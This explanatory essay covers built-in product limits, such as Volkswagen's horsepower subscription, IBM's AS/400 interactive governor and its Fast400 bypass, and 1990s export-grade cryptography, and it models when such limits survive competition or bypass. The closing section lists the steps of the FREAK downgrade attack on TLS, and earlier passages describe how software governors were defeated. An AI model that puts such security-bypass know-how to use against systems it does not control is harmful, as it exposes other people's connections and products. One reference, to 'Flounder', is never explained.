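# How long built-in limits on technologies last under competition, and what this means for AI

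## What a built-in limit is and how it can end

A built-in limit is a restriction that designers put into a product so that it does less than its parts would allow. Makers of computers, cars, graphics cards and weapons have all built such limits, sometimes by choice and sometimes because a government told them to, and AI companies now place limits on their own models. The Volkswagen ID.3, an electric hatchback, is a simple example because owners can pay for more power without getting a new motor. Auto Express reported in August 2025, in *Forget Netflix, Volkswagen locks horsepower behind paid subscription*, that two versions of the car produce 201 brake horsepower, or 228 if the owner pays £16.50 a month. Owners can instead pay £649 once, according to PC Gamer.

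A product's latent capability is what it could do without the limit, which for this car includes the extra 27 horsepower. Volkswagen's limit is a throttle, which reduces the speed, volume or quality of what a product delivers. Other limits block a function completely, such as the one that stops a photocopier from copying banknotes. The setter is the party that imposes the limit and can officially lift it. In this case it is Volkswagen, but it can also be a group of makers acting together, or a government.

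Limits tend to disadvantage somebody, and when rivals sell the same product without one, that includes the maker. Competitive pressure is the loss of sales, users or strategic position that a party suffers by keeping a limit its rivals lack. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, for example, Biddle, England and two colleagues, all at Microsoft, discussed a proposal that media players should check every file for a hidden copyright mark. A player with such a detector is "strictly less useful" to its owner than a rival without one, so they expected few makers to include it unless a law required them all to.

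### Who loses by a limit

Setters have three main purposes, and who wants a limit gone depends a good deal on which of them the setter had.

Makers often limit a product so that they can earn more from some buyers than from others. Tesla used to sell cars with a 75 kilowatt-hour battery that software limited to 60, at a lower price than the unrestricted version (Electrek, 2017). The buyer loses out by carrying around a battery he cannot fully use, although he paid less for the car. He can usually remove the limit lawfully by paying the maker for the remaining capacity.

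Governments use limits to deny a capability to an adversary. They mostly do this through export controls, laws that forbid or condition the sale of a technology abroad, and makers respond by building a weaker version that they may still sell. US regulations, in the eCFR's *§ 768.7 Procedures*, describe the target as items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of a hostile country. These controls are meant to hurt the adversary, but they also hurt ordinary foreign customers, as well as the exporter if a foreign rival offers the full-strength product. Some of the strongest pressure on this kind of limit can therefore come from industry in the country that imposed it.

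The remaining purpose is to prevent harm. Modern diesel trucks inject diesel exhaust fluid to clean their exhaust. When the fluid runs out or a sensor fails, the engine's software can limit the truck to as little as five miles per hour within hours, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The slowdown was meant to enforce the EPA's emissions standards. The trucker or farmer bears nearly all of the burden, while the people who breathe the cleaner air are scattered, and few of them are likely to have heard of the rule. Unlike the Tesla driver, the trucker cannot pay to restore full speed.

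Some limits serve more than one of these purposes, and a setter may announce one while caring more about another.

### The ways a limit ends

The simplest way for a limit to end is for the setter to lift it, which can take little work when the capability is already in the product. When Hurricane Irma approached Florida in September 2017, one Tesla owner asked the company for access to the rest of his battery's capacity so that he could get away faster, as Korosec (2017) recounts in *Why Tesla Was Right to Extend Its Cars’ Battery Life During Irma*. Tesla then remotely unlocked the full battery for drivers leaving the state.

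In a bypass, someone other than the setter, such as a user, removes or avoids a limit, by altering software or rewiring a part, for example.

A limit can also become pointless while still in place, because buyers turn to a substitute, meaning a rival product or added service that supplies the withheld capability. US export law has a formal test for this, called foreign availability. The test is met when a country can get enough items of comparable quality from outside the United States to make the control "ineffective". Under the eCFR definition, an item is ordinarily available if the country produces it or can obtain it from a third country. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that the item is available, the control normally ends. The President can keep it for six months on national security grounds, and for up to twelve more, while the government negotiates with the supplying countries to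 close off the alternative. If the talks fail, the control ends. The rule covers sales, not product design, but a limit built only to satisfy an export control loses its legal basis when the control ends.

If makers build in a limit because the law requires it, the government can repeal or loosen that law. The EPA has been loosening the diesel slowdown in steps. In August 2025 it issued guidance that gives operators of farm machinery up to 100 hours to fix a fault before the machine goes idle, up from four. By July 2026 manufacturers had made the new software available for over a million engines, according to an EPA timeline (2026). For trucks, the final speed cap rises from 5 to 25 miles per hour, as Transport Topics reported in *EPA proposes end to DEF derates to mixed reception*. In July 2026 the EPA (2026) proposed to drop the slowdown from new engines and warn the driver with a light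 or a sound instead. The US Small Business Administration estimated that the August 2025 change would save family farms $727 million a year. The administration was campaigning for the change, but its estimate gives some idea of why farmers complained.

Repeal does not by itself change products that people already own. The July proposal covers newly made engines. For vehicles already on the road, the agency only asked for comments on whether it should let manufacturers make the same change.

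Finally, the reason for a limit can disappear. A throttle meant to deter cryptocurrency miners serves no purpose once mining stops being profitable. Whoever set the limit still doesn't have to remove it, and some limits probably remain because removing them isn't worth anyone's time.

A limit can also stay in use after it has stopped working. The film industry protected DVDs with an encryption scheme called the content scrambling system. Biddle and colleagues describe how the code that defeated it spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although US law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools. Companies kept selling protected discs, and Biddle and colleagues report that sales were "beyond the wildest expectations of the industry". So it matters both whether the setter still applies a limit and whether the limit still stops the people it was meant to stop. A limit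 can also remain mostly effective after someone finds a bypass, if only a few experts can use it.

### When rivals all keep the same limit

Suppose several rival makers keep a limit, and any one of them could win customers by dropping it. Economists' standard model for this is the repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice again and again and can react to what the others did last time. An early source is *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971). *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, uses the model to explain how firms can keep prices high without an explicit agreement if each expects that undercutting the others will start a price war. In the same way, makers can keep a limit if each expects that dropping it will lead the others to drop it too.

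Let C be a firm's profit per period while everyone keeps the limit. A firm that drops it earns D for one period, before the others react. They then drop theirs too, and everyone earns P per period from then on. Let δ be the weight a firm puts on the next period compared with this one, between 0 (the future counts for nothing) and 1 (it counts as much as today). Keeping the limit is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ),

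and dropping it is worth

D + δP + δ²P + … = D + δP / (1 − δ).

Keeping the limit pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second, which works out to

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

With C = 10, D = 16 and P = 6, a defector gains 6 now and loses 4 in every later period, so the threshold is 6/10, or 0.6. Ivaldi and colleagues note that a firm that can borrow freely at rate R has δ = 1/(1 + R), so a weight of 0.6 corresponds to an interest rate of about 67% per period. If a period is a year, almost any healthy firm is patient enough not to defect. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, works through a similar example with a threshold of 0.5 and concludes that only extremely impatient players would be much tempted to defect.

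On these numbers shared limits look quite sturdy, but less so when the assumptions change. One assumption is that rivals notice a defection at once. If a defector earns its 16 for two periods before anyone reacts, the threshold rises to 0.77, and with four periods to 0.88. The threshold also rises with the number of firms. In the price model of Ivaldi and colleagues, it is 0.5 for two equal firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten, because each firm has a smaller share to protect and more to take from the others. New entrants weaken shared limits too, because existing firms have less to lose by defecting first if a newcomer without the limit is likely to spoil the market anyway.

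A limit is hardest to keep when the first firm to drop it gains a lasting lead. Suppose that firm keeps enough customers to earn 12 a period for good, even after the others follow. It then does better in the first period (16 against 10) and in every later one (12 against 10). The formula gives a threshold of 1.5, and since δ cannot exceed 1, no firm is patient enough to keep the limit. A smaller lead also makes the limit harder to keep. If the firm ends up with 9 a period, the threshold is 0.86. Ivaldi and colleagues reach a related conclusion about innovative markets, where one firm may make a breakthrough that drives its rival out. Firms that expect to lose their market position soon have little reason to fear retaliation. A 20% chance of such a breakthrough in each period raises their two-firm threshold from 0.5 to 0.625, and a 50% chance raises it to 1.

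A known end date creates a different problem. If everyone knows which period is the last, nobody has a reason to keep the limit in that period. Nobody then has a reason to keep it in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Real people are less ruthless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they behave in long games of fixed length much as they do in open-ended ones until the final few rounds.

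Even where the condition holds, it shows only that a shared limit can last. Everyone defecting is also a stable outcome of the same game and, by a result known as the folk theorem, so is almost any other pattern of behaviour if the players are patient enough. Rasmusen concludes that it is meaningless to claim that theory predicts one particular pattern. The simple version of the game also assumes that firms are equal and see each other's moves correctly. In practice, a firm with lower costs has less to fear from a price war, and a firm that misreads a rival's move may retaliate against a defection that never happened. A government can also change the payoffs. With the numbers above, a fine of more than 6 for dropping the limit would remove the temptation to do so.

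### When a bypass pays

Bypassing a limit usually takes a large effort once and a small one for each unit afterwards. Let F be the one-off cost of working out the method, c the cost of applying it to one unit, and g the gain from each unit freed. For n units the bypass pays when n × g exceeds F + n × c, that is, when

n > F / (g − c).

Suppose a workshop spends 100,000 on finding a way round a throttle, and each unit then costs 5 to alter and is worth 200 more afterwards. The net gain is 195 per unit, so the bypass pays from 513 units upwards (100,000/195 is about 512.8). That is a tiny share of the units of a product that sells in the millions. If only forty of a machine exist, the bypass would lose money, so whoever set the throttle has little to worry about from people who would bypass it for profit.

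The cost per unit, c, explains most of the difference between software and physical limits. If c rises from 5 to 150 because a technician has to open each unit and replace a part, the workshop needs more than 2,000 units for the bypass to pay. If c rises to 200, the bypass never pays. Schneier (2016) compares mechanical and electronic door locks in *Class Breaks*. Someone who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, even if its lock has the same design. An attacker who finds a flaw in an electronic hotel lock can make a card that opens every door, and if he publishes his software, so can anyone else.

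Publishing a working method on the internet also changes the calculation, because later users avoid the cost F and only have to compare g with c, which is close to zero for a download. The person who first incurs F need not expect a profit. Biddle and colleagues assume that some fraction of users, possibly experts, will defeat any copy protection on a widely sold product. They call a protection scheme weak if it is "break-once, break everywhere", and strong if what an attacker learns from one device does not help with the next. A software limit therefore need not be as fragile as a hotel lock, though Biddle and colleagues observed that most commercial schemes of their day were weak in this sense. Small-scale copying of physical goods was usually uneconomic, and police and courts could stop large-scale copying.

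The threshold leaves out the setter's response. Many makers can update their products after sale, and each update that closes the hole may force the attacker to pay roughly F again. The law also matters, particularly for business customers, who mostly try to stay legal, according to Biddle and colleagues. An expected penalty of 100 per unit would raise the workshop's break-even point from 513 units to 1,053. The setter's own price also caps g. Volkswagen sells the same horsepower for £649, so no ID.3 owner has a reason to pay more than that for a bypass. A limit meant to deny an adversary a capability or to prevent harm usually has no official price, and the gain from defeating it may be far larger.

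Both models mostly leave out politics. American truckers and farmers got the diesel slowdown loosened by complaining to the government, and neither counting units nor comparing C with D would have predicted when that would work. Both models also count only the gains and losses of the people deciding whether to drop a limit. They leave out harm to bystanders unless a law, a court or an angry public turns that harm into a loss for the people deciding.

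## Computers slowed until the customer pays

Computer makers have long sold fast and slow versions of physically the same machine. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), once a large American computer company, did this with its VAX 8500 series, as Winalski (2018), in *Old mainframe I/O speed*, recalls from his time in its engineering department. To add a cheaper model to the range without designing a new processor, DEC's engineers slowed an existing model by padding its microcode, the lowest layer of a processor's programming, with instructions that do nothing. Customers could later buy new microcode that restored the original speed.

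### Why makers damage their own products

Economists call a product like Flounder a damaged good. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, explain that a manufacturer may spoil part of its output to charge different buyers different prices. Because it usually can't tell which buyers would pay more, it makes the cheap version poor enough to put them off. Varian (1997), in *Versioning Information Goods*, quotes a nineteenth-century French economist who thought that railways left third-class carriages without roofs mainly to stop people who could afford second class from travelling third, rather than to save money.

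In 1990 IBM released the LaserPrinter E, a much-cited example of a damaged good. It printed five pages a minute, while the standard LaserPrinter printed ten, and Varian reports that the difference was a chip that made the printer wait. The University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* credits the discovery to PC Magazine, which found the two printers identical apart from the added chips. At the launch, Tech Monitor wrote instead that the cheaper model used a five-page-a-minute engine from another manufacturer, Okidata. But it also wrote that owners could convert the printer to the ten-page model, which fits better with PC Magazine's finding.

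Intel's 486SX processor, from 1991, was a 486 with its floating-point unit disabled. That unit does fast arithmetic on numbers with fractions, which mattered a lot for engineering design software but hardly at all for word processing. Buyers who wanted it could add a second chip, the 487, which was a complete 486 that shut down the first chip and took over its work. From 1992 Intel left the unit out of the 486SX to save money, so chips made that way had no disabled unit to unlock.

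McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, works out when the practice pays. Let v be what a buyer would pay for the full product, λ(v) what the same buyer would pay for the damaged one, and c the cost of making either. A maker with some control over its prices gains by selling both if

(λ(v) − c) / (v − c)

falls as v rises, around the price it would charge for the full product alone. In other words, the damage has to take away a larger share of the value for buyers who prize the product most.

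Suppose 10 large firms each value a computer at 1,000 and a slowed version at 500, while 20 small firms each value them at 400 and 350. For simplicity, production costs nothing. The slowed version keeps half the computer's value for large firms and seven-eighths for small ones, so the condition holds.

| What the maker sells | Price of full version | Price of slowed version | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
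| Full version, to large firms only | 1,000 | – | 10,000 |
| Full version, to everyone | 400 | – | 12,000 |
| Both versions | 850 | 350 | 15,500 |
| Both versions, when a rival sells the full product at 400 | 400 | 350 | 11,000 |

A large firm could buy the slowed machine for 350 and be 150 better off (500 − 350), so it will buy the full one only if that leaves it at least as well off. The maker therefore can't charge more than 850 for the full version (1,000 − 150). If slowing the machine halved its value to everybody, the small firms would pay only 200 for the slowed version, and the maker could charge at most 700 for the full one. It would earn 11,000 from selling both, which is less than it would earn by selling everyone the full machine at 400.

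Customers lose from the damage in this example, since the large firms pay 850 for a computer they could have had for 400. But if there were only 10 small firms, the maker's best single price would be 1,000, and the small firms would not buy. Selling two versions would then raise the maker's revenue from 10,000 to 12,000, save each large firm 150 and let the small firms buy computers. Deneckere and McAfee point out that damaging goods can benefit the seller without hurting any buyer, and Varian suggests asking whether the cheap version reaches people the maker would not otherwise have served.

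In the last row of the table, another company sells an equally good machine at 400, so nobody will pay more than that for this one. Selling two versions then earns at most 11,000, while selling everyone the full machine at 400 earns 12,000 (assuming that customers stay put when prices are equal). The limit now loses the maker money even though nobody has found a way round it. McAfee likewise notes that a competitive market would offer only the full-quality product when damaging it saves nothing.

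Competition removes this kind of limit only if a rival offers the full product. In May 1992 Cyrix, a small chip company, released a competitor to Intel's 486SX at $119, and within days Intel cut its price from $286 to match. Cyrix's chip had no floating-point unit either, so the competition lowered the price without removing the limit.

For competition to remove the limit, customers must also be able to switch to the rival without much expense. Suppose that switching costs each firm s, for new software and retraining. The maker can then charge large firms 400 + s for the full version, up to the old ceiling of 850, and earn 11,000 + 10s by selling two versions. This is more than 12,000 once s exceeds 100, a tenth of what the computer is worth to a large firm. Fairly modest switching costs can therefore make the limit profitable again, and customers of IBM's AS/400 faced large ones.

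### The governor on IBM's AS/400

The AS/400, which IBM later renamed the iSeries, was a computer for running a company's orders, stock and accounts. Many customers ran programs that their own staff had written over the years. Some of the work was interactive, meaning that an employee typed into a text screen and waited for the answer. Users called these screens green screens, and they ran over the 5250 protocol. The rest was batch work, such as printing a month's invoices, which the computer did with nobody at the screen.

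IBM charged separately for interactive work, although the same processor handled it and other work. The trade journalist Prickett Morgan (2006) reports in *The Governor-Buster Saga Starts Again with MAX400* that in the early 1990s IBM sold machines with little or no interactive capacity as "servers" and the others as "systems". Servers cost much less, although the hardware was identical. Later in the decade, customers bought interactive capacity as an expensive feature card, which he thought was probably just a software key. IBM's *iSeries Handbook* (2001) lists interactive features separately from processor features for several models.

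An operating system job called CFINT, which customers nicknamed the governor, enforced the split. *GoFaster Governor Buster Marketed, With Discretion* (Woodie, 2010) describes how CFINT used up processor time itself when interactive work reached the share the customer had paid for. Much like DEC's do-nothing instructions, it slowed the green screens by wasting capacity.

Whittemore (2002), in *Green Screen Tax*, a message to an online forum, compares his company's new iSeries with the machine it replaced. The new machine had a total capacity of 1,070 in IBM's units, of which interactive work could use 50, or just under 5%. The old one had offered 30 out of 220, about 14%. Some people who replied saw nothing wrong with this, since his interactive capacity had gone up by two-thirds. One of them argued that IBM had cut the price of interactive capacity but had discounted batch capacity even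 more steeply.

Another user in Whittemore's thread said his company had upgraded from 810 units to 2,000 to speed up its batch work and kept its interactive allowance at 240. CFINT soon began slowing interactive work, although the staff were doing no more of it than before. He suspected that a demanding job took the same percentage of a fast processor as of a slow one, only for less time, and so exceeded the allowance, which was now a smaller percentage of the total. The company paid IBM to raise the allowance to 560, and the slowdowns stopped.

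IBM's pricing looks like a case of damaged goods, because the cheap machine lacked the interactive capacity that companies with years of green-screen programs needed. Those companies had nowhere else to run their programs cheaply. Customers who wanted a machine for web pages or databases could buy one from many other companies, so IBM had good reason to price batch capacity low.

### Fast400 and the fight over it

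In October 2001 a small company called TigerTools announced Fast400, a program that lifted the governor. According to headlines collected in *Fast400 Founder Sues Big Blue* (Prickett Morgan, 2004), IBM issued patches against Fast400 within about six weeks, and by June 2002 it was also using its licensing contracts against the program. IBM bundled the patches with ordinary fixes for the operating system. In the instructions for one bundle, which Whittemore copied into his message, IBM warned that the bundle might disable programs that got round "control technology designed to limit interactive capacity to purchased levels", and customers agreed to this by installing it.

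Fast400's programmer kept adapting the software to the patches. Prickett Morgan (2004), in *New Fast400 Reseller Is Raring to Go*, observed that IBM had been trying to stop it for nearly three years without success. He also reports that about 2,500 companies bought Fast400 in its first year under a reseller on the Isle of Man, at $1,000 per processor per year. That comes to at least $2.5 million at list price, for a product that seems to have needed one exceptionally skilled programmer, so Fast400 probably sold far more than a bypass needs to sell to be profitable.

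By 2004 an American reseller was charging $2,000 a year for Fast400. At the time, IBM sold a small machine rated at 500 units for $11,500 and one rated at 1,000 for $29,900, and the reseller said that Fast400 could turn the first into the second. The $18,400 difference would have paid for about nine years of Fast400. This was a sales pitch, though, and the reseller avoided the question of whether Fast400 could unlock interactive work on new machines sold with almost no capacity for it.

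The people behind Fast400 hid their names for fear of IBM. They turned out to be Jim Stracka, who had earlier founded a security software company, and Leif Svalgaard, a well-known AS/400 programmer. On 25 November 2002 they met IBM's lawyers in a Houston hotel room, where FBI agents arrested Stracka. He spent the night in jail and posted a $500,000 bond the next day.

The two sides disagreed about almost everything else, according to Prickett Morgan, who read the court papers. IBM alleged that Stracka had tried to extort $25 million in return for withdrawing Fast400. Stracka said he had come to negotiate the sale of his product, which is legal, and his lawyers claimed that the agents burst in with guns drawn. IBM apparently also believed that nobody could have written Fast400 without illegal access to IBM's source code, which Stracka denied.

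No court decided who was right. Prosecutors dropped the charges "without prejudice", which left them free to bring the case again. In a filing, IBM attributed the decision to a change of prosecutor and "timing concerns". Stracka sued IBM in May 2004 for the damage to his reputation and business, among other things. In August a federal judge refused IBM's request to dismiss the suit, which meant only that it could go ahead.

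The parties settled in November 2005. In a notice dated 16 November, which DeLong forwarded to an AS/400 users' mailing list, Stracka told customers that Fast400 was no longer for sale and that he would not renew their contracts. IBM would not discuss the matter. According to the press article that DeLong quotes, IBM "probably" controlled the code, and by the following year Prickett Morgan was reporting this as fact. The settlement did not resolve whether Fast400 had ever been illegal. Its American reseller had argued that it broke no licence because it did not alter the protected inner layer of IBM's software.

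### How much of the limit IBM gave up

IBM changed its pricing in January 2003, while Fast400 was still on sale. Customers could now choose between a standard edition, with enough interactive capacity to run the system console, and a more expensive enterprise edition with no limit. The standard edition was, if anything, more restricted than before. Woodie writes that IBM made the change largely to calm the uproar over the governor and to counter Fast400, and Prickett Morgan also credits the annoyance that Fast400 caused. Neither cites an explanation from IBM.

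Bypasses therefore still had a market. A Barcelona company, American Top Tools, had sold a rival program called GoFaster since 2002, according to Woodie. Kisco Information Systems began selling it in the United States around the end of 2004. Kisco's president told Prickett Morgan that IBM had issued patches to block it, but that they didn't work.

In 2006 a South Korean company launched MAX400 in North America, at $1,900 for six months on the smallest machines. MAX400 made interactive work look like batch work, so the governor never started. IBM itself approved some workarounds, including its WebFacing tool, for customers who were updating the look of their old green-screen programs.

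GoFaster was still on sale in January 2010, and its maker was about to release a new version. A company representative told Woodie that most of the machines sold over the previous decade had limited interactive capacity, and that he expected to have customers for another ten years. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but more than eight years after the first bypass, IBM was still selling machines with the limit and other companies were still selling ways around it.

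### Why Intel's customers refused

Intel tried something similar twice, with less success. In 2010 its Upgrade Service let owners of one cheap Pentium processor buy a licence key, a code that switched on extra cache memory and Hyper-Threading already built into the chip. Hyper-Threading lets each processor core work on two tasks at once. According to TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go hardware upgrades*, the technology press and hobbyists were hostile and Intel soon dropped the service.

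The second attempt was for server processors. TechSpot reports that Intel presented it in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon and later renamed it Intel On Demand. The processors contained circuits for jobs such as encryption, compression and moving data, but on some models these were inactive until the customer paid. Customers could buy a one-off licence, which Intel could activate in the factory or after purchase, or pay per use through companies such as HPE and Lenovo. Proposals for offline licensing, in which an AI chip would run only while it holds an unused, signed licence, cite Intel On Demand as a precedent.

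On 10 November 2025 Intel archived the programme's public code, meaning that the company no longer maintains it. Intel also removed many related pages from its website but made no formal announcement. TechRadar blames a lack of demand. Cloud companies, which buy processors in huge numbers, saw little reason to pay again for parts of chips they already owned, and smaller buyers worried about long-term costs and complexity.

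IBM kept such limits on its mainframes, the large computers on which many banks run their accounts. In 2013, ten years after the change to the AS/400's successor, it was still selling mainframes and large Power servers with processors and memory that customers could pay to activate later. *IBM Locks Down Licensed Internal Code On Power, Mainframe Systems* (Prickett Morgan, 2013) reports that from August of that year customers had to sign a licence for the machine code on these models. Only IBM could grant the licence, and customers could not transfer it to another owner. Prickett Morgan guessed that IBM had heard of a new way around the limits, or feared one, and had concluded that it could not secure the machines with technical measures alone.

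The strength of the locks explains little about these outcomes. At least three products bypassed the AS/400 governor, yet IBM kept charging for interactive capacity. TechRadar and TechSpot blame customers for the end of Intel On Demand and mention no bypass.

Switching costs fit these cases better. An AS/400 customer who wanted to escape the governor could replace the system or rewrite its programs so that batch jobs did the heavy work. One user in Whittemore's thread warned that the rewriting would take more than a weekend. A cloud company could leave Intel's extra circuits switched off and do the same work on the ordinary processor cores, or it could buy servers with AMD processors, which run most of the same software.

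IBM's customers also depended on it for fixes, upgrades and support. GoFaster's maker told Woodie it would not name any of its customers because they needed to stay on good terms with IBM, and its resellers were just as discreet. The American company that sold Fast400 openly in 2004 was not an official IBM partner, so IBM had little power over it. Contracts and dependence on IBM probably kept many companies from using a working bypass, although at least 2,500 used one.

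IBM and Intel are hard to compare because they charged for different things. Intel charged for optional extras that many customers may not have wanted at any price, while IBM charged for work that its customers did all day. If Intel had locked half of each processor's cores, customers might have paid, or they might have left sooner. Intel's two schemes also differed, since the first was aimed at owners of cheap home computers, who had no contract to protect and could do without the upgrade.

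Switching costs can also shrink over time. Whittemore's company once ran entirely on IBM machines, but by 2002 it was moving more and more of its work to PCs and an outsourced website. He worried that the governor was driving companies like his towards Windows. IBM's iSeries sales fell by 28% in the second quarter of 2004, according to Prickett Morgan, who doesn't say how much of the fall, if any, was due to the governor. But each program that a customer moved to another system gave that customer less reason to pay IBM for interactive capacity.

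## Export-grade cryptography

Encryption scrambles data so that only somebody with the right key can read it. In the 1990s US law classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it, so American software companies deliberately weakened the encryption in products they sold abroad. The US government set this limit because it wanted foreigners to use encryption that its agencies could break. Unlike IBM, which had earned money from its governor, these companies gained nothing from weak encryption and spent years lobbying for permission to sell stronger products.

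### What 40 bits and 512 bits meant

A key is a secret number, and each bit (binary digit) added to its length doubles the work of trying every possible key. For much of the 1990s, companies could fairly easily get permission to export software with 40-bit keys. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, such keys, and computers that test a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all at a billion a second |
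|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 41 bits | 2.2 trillion | 37 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

RSA, a widely used public-key system, needs much longer keys because an attacker doesn't have to try every possible key. A website publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone can use it to encrypt a message that only the site can read. An attacker who finds the two primes can read the message too, and there are fairly quick methods for finding them. Export rules capped RSA keys at 512 bits, or about 155 digits. Researchers first factored an RSA key of this size in 1999, according to *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017).

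Secure websites used both kinds of key. The browser encrypted a secret with the site's RSA key and sent it to the site. Both sides then used the secret to derive the shorter key that encrypted the rest of the traffic. An attacker who broke either key could read all of that traffic.

### Strong browsers with weak modes

Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, designed the SSL protocol for secure websites. Later versions are called TLS. At the start of a connection, the browser sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, called cipher suites, and the website picks one. Netscape included some deliberately weak suites, with "export" in their names, to satisfy the export rules. American editions of software usually had them too, because they had to communicate with the weaker editions sold abroad (McGuireWoods, *Encryption and the Consequences of Public Policy*, 2015).

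*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) describes how SSL version 2 weakened encryption for export. A browser in export mode still used a 128-bit key but sent 88 of its bits unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had to guess only the other 40.

International browsers also contained full-strength encryption. From 1997 the US government let companies such as VeriSign issue special certificates, which are signed files that prove a website's identity, to approved banks. The browser opened a weak connection, found a marker in the bank's certificate and reconnected with a 128-bit key. Microsoft called this server-gated cryptography and Netscape called it International Step-Up. The certificate worked much like a licence key, except that the bank held it rather than the browser's owner. A customer in Germany could therefore use the same browser with 128-bit encryption at his bank and 40-bit encryption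 at a bookshop.

Since the strong ciphers were already in the program, a bypass only had to make the browser offer them to everyone. Farrell McKay wrote a free patch called Fortify that did this for international copies of Netscape, and each user needed only a short download. But people would look for a patch only if they knew their encryption was weak and cared about it, and most probably never looked.

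### The case for the controls

That indifference helped make the controls useful to the government. Its agencies learned a great deal from intercepted foreign messages, and Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, write that police and intelligence services expected the growth of commercial cryptography to deprive them of sources. Export rules could not stop a foreign army from writing its own encryption software, but they could keep strong encryption out of ordinary products. Most people, including plenty of criminals and minor officials, use whatever encryption a product comes with. Controls that some people could get around might therefore still have been worth keeping, because they delayed the spread of strong encryption by years.

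Americans could still use encryption of any strength at home, so the policy mainly burdened foreign users and exporters. The government has published little about what it learned from weakly encrypted traffic, which makes the policy's benefits much harder to judge than its harms.

### How the limit fell

Foreign substitutes were available as early as 1995, when two Australian programmers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, began giving away SSLeay, a full-strength implementation of Netscape's protocol that anyone outside the United States could build into a product. Few other governments blocked such software. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a survey by a coalition of civil liberties groups, found strong domestic controls on encryption in only a small number of countries.

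Under the foreign availability test described earlier, products like SSLeay might have ended the American export control. In November 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which regulates ordinary exports, but his order also exempted encryption from the test. The stated reason was that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed.

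The government also tried to get other countries to adopt similar limits. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 33 countries, extended their controls to mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. According to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey*, they dropped that limit two years later.

Volunteers kept showing how weak the permitted keys were. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez recovered a 40-bit Netscape key in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 machines. In July 1998 a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had built for less than $250,000 broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key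 in about 12 seconds. These demonstrations made it difficult to tell customers that such encryption was good enough, though they can't have taught the government much, since it had chosen 40 bits because the keys were breakable.

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein argued in court that source code is speech and that the government could not make him get a licence to publish his. A federal appeals panel agreed in May 1999. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, a bill to loosen controls on encryption, won an "impressive show of support" in Congress, according to Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015), but it never became law.

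The government gave way in stages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, it first eased the rules for banks and for products with key recovery, a feature that lets someone other than the user obtain the key. In 1998 it relaxed controls on 56-bit products generally, and on stronger products for insurers, foreign subsidiaries of American companies and some other buyers. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most buyers after a technical review. Companies and privacy groups criticised the details, so it widened the plan and issued the final rules in January 2000.

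Sellers still had to report who their buyers were, and could not sell to seven countries that the United States regarded as sponsors of terrorism, as the journalist Chalmers wrote at the time. The Bureau of Export Administration, which ran the controls, adds in its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) that the government could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies.

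People who followed the dispute disagree about what decided it. Harris (2014) thinks the main reason was Bernstein's case, in a message to a cryptography mailing list titled *On 40-bit encryption*. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes a "protracted tug of war" between the computer industry and the government. Diffie and Landau took part in it as employees of Sun Microsystems, which they say put seven years of work into the issue. Danielle Kehl, who co-wrote a history of the dispute for the think tank New America, credits an alliance of privacy activists, technical experts, business leaders and politicians from both parties, in a statement in Inside Sources' *The Battle Over Encryption Backdoors Started in the 90s* (2015). The Bureau of Export Administration mentions the growth of the market for security products in its explanation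 of why the policy kept changing.

The order of the concessions suggests that commercial pressure mattered most. Banks, insurers and American subsidiaries, all customers that exporters badly wanted to serve, got strong encryption well before the public did. The early exceptions did little for academics with source code to publish. The court ruling may still have affected the timing, because the White House announced the main relaxation only four months later. The final rules also freed most publicly available source code. Foreign products probably gave the lobbyists their best argument, because each sale lost to a foreign rival cost an American company money, and the buyer got strong encryption anyway.

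### Weak modes that outlived the policy

The new rules allowed companies to sell strong encryption everywhere but didn't require anyone to remove the weak modes. Some older software still depended on those modes, according to *FREAK Attack*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In 2015 and 2016 researchers published three attacks that used the weak modes against modern connections.

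The first was FREAK, in March 2015. The attacker has to sit between the browser and the website, for instance by controlling a wireless network. Beurdouche and colleagues, who discovered the flaw, explain the steps:

1. The browser asks the website for an ordinary RSA connection, and the attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA.
2. If the site still supports that mode, it replies with a temporary 512-bit key, signed with its real key.
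3. The attacker passes the short key on. The browser never asked for it and should reject it, but many browsers had a bug that made them use it.
4. The browser encrypts its secret with the short key. The attacker, who has factored that key, reads the secret and works out the keys for the whole connection.
5. Browser and site normally finish by comparing records of the messages they have exchanged, which would reveal the change. The attacker can now forge these final messages too.

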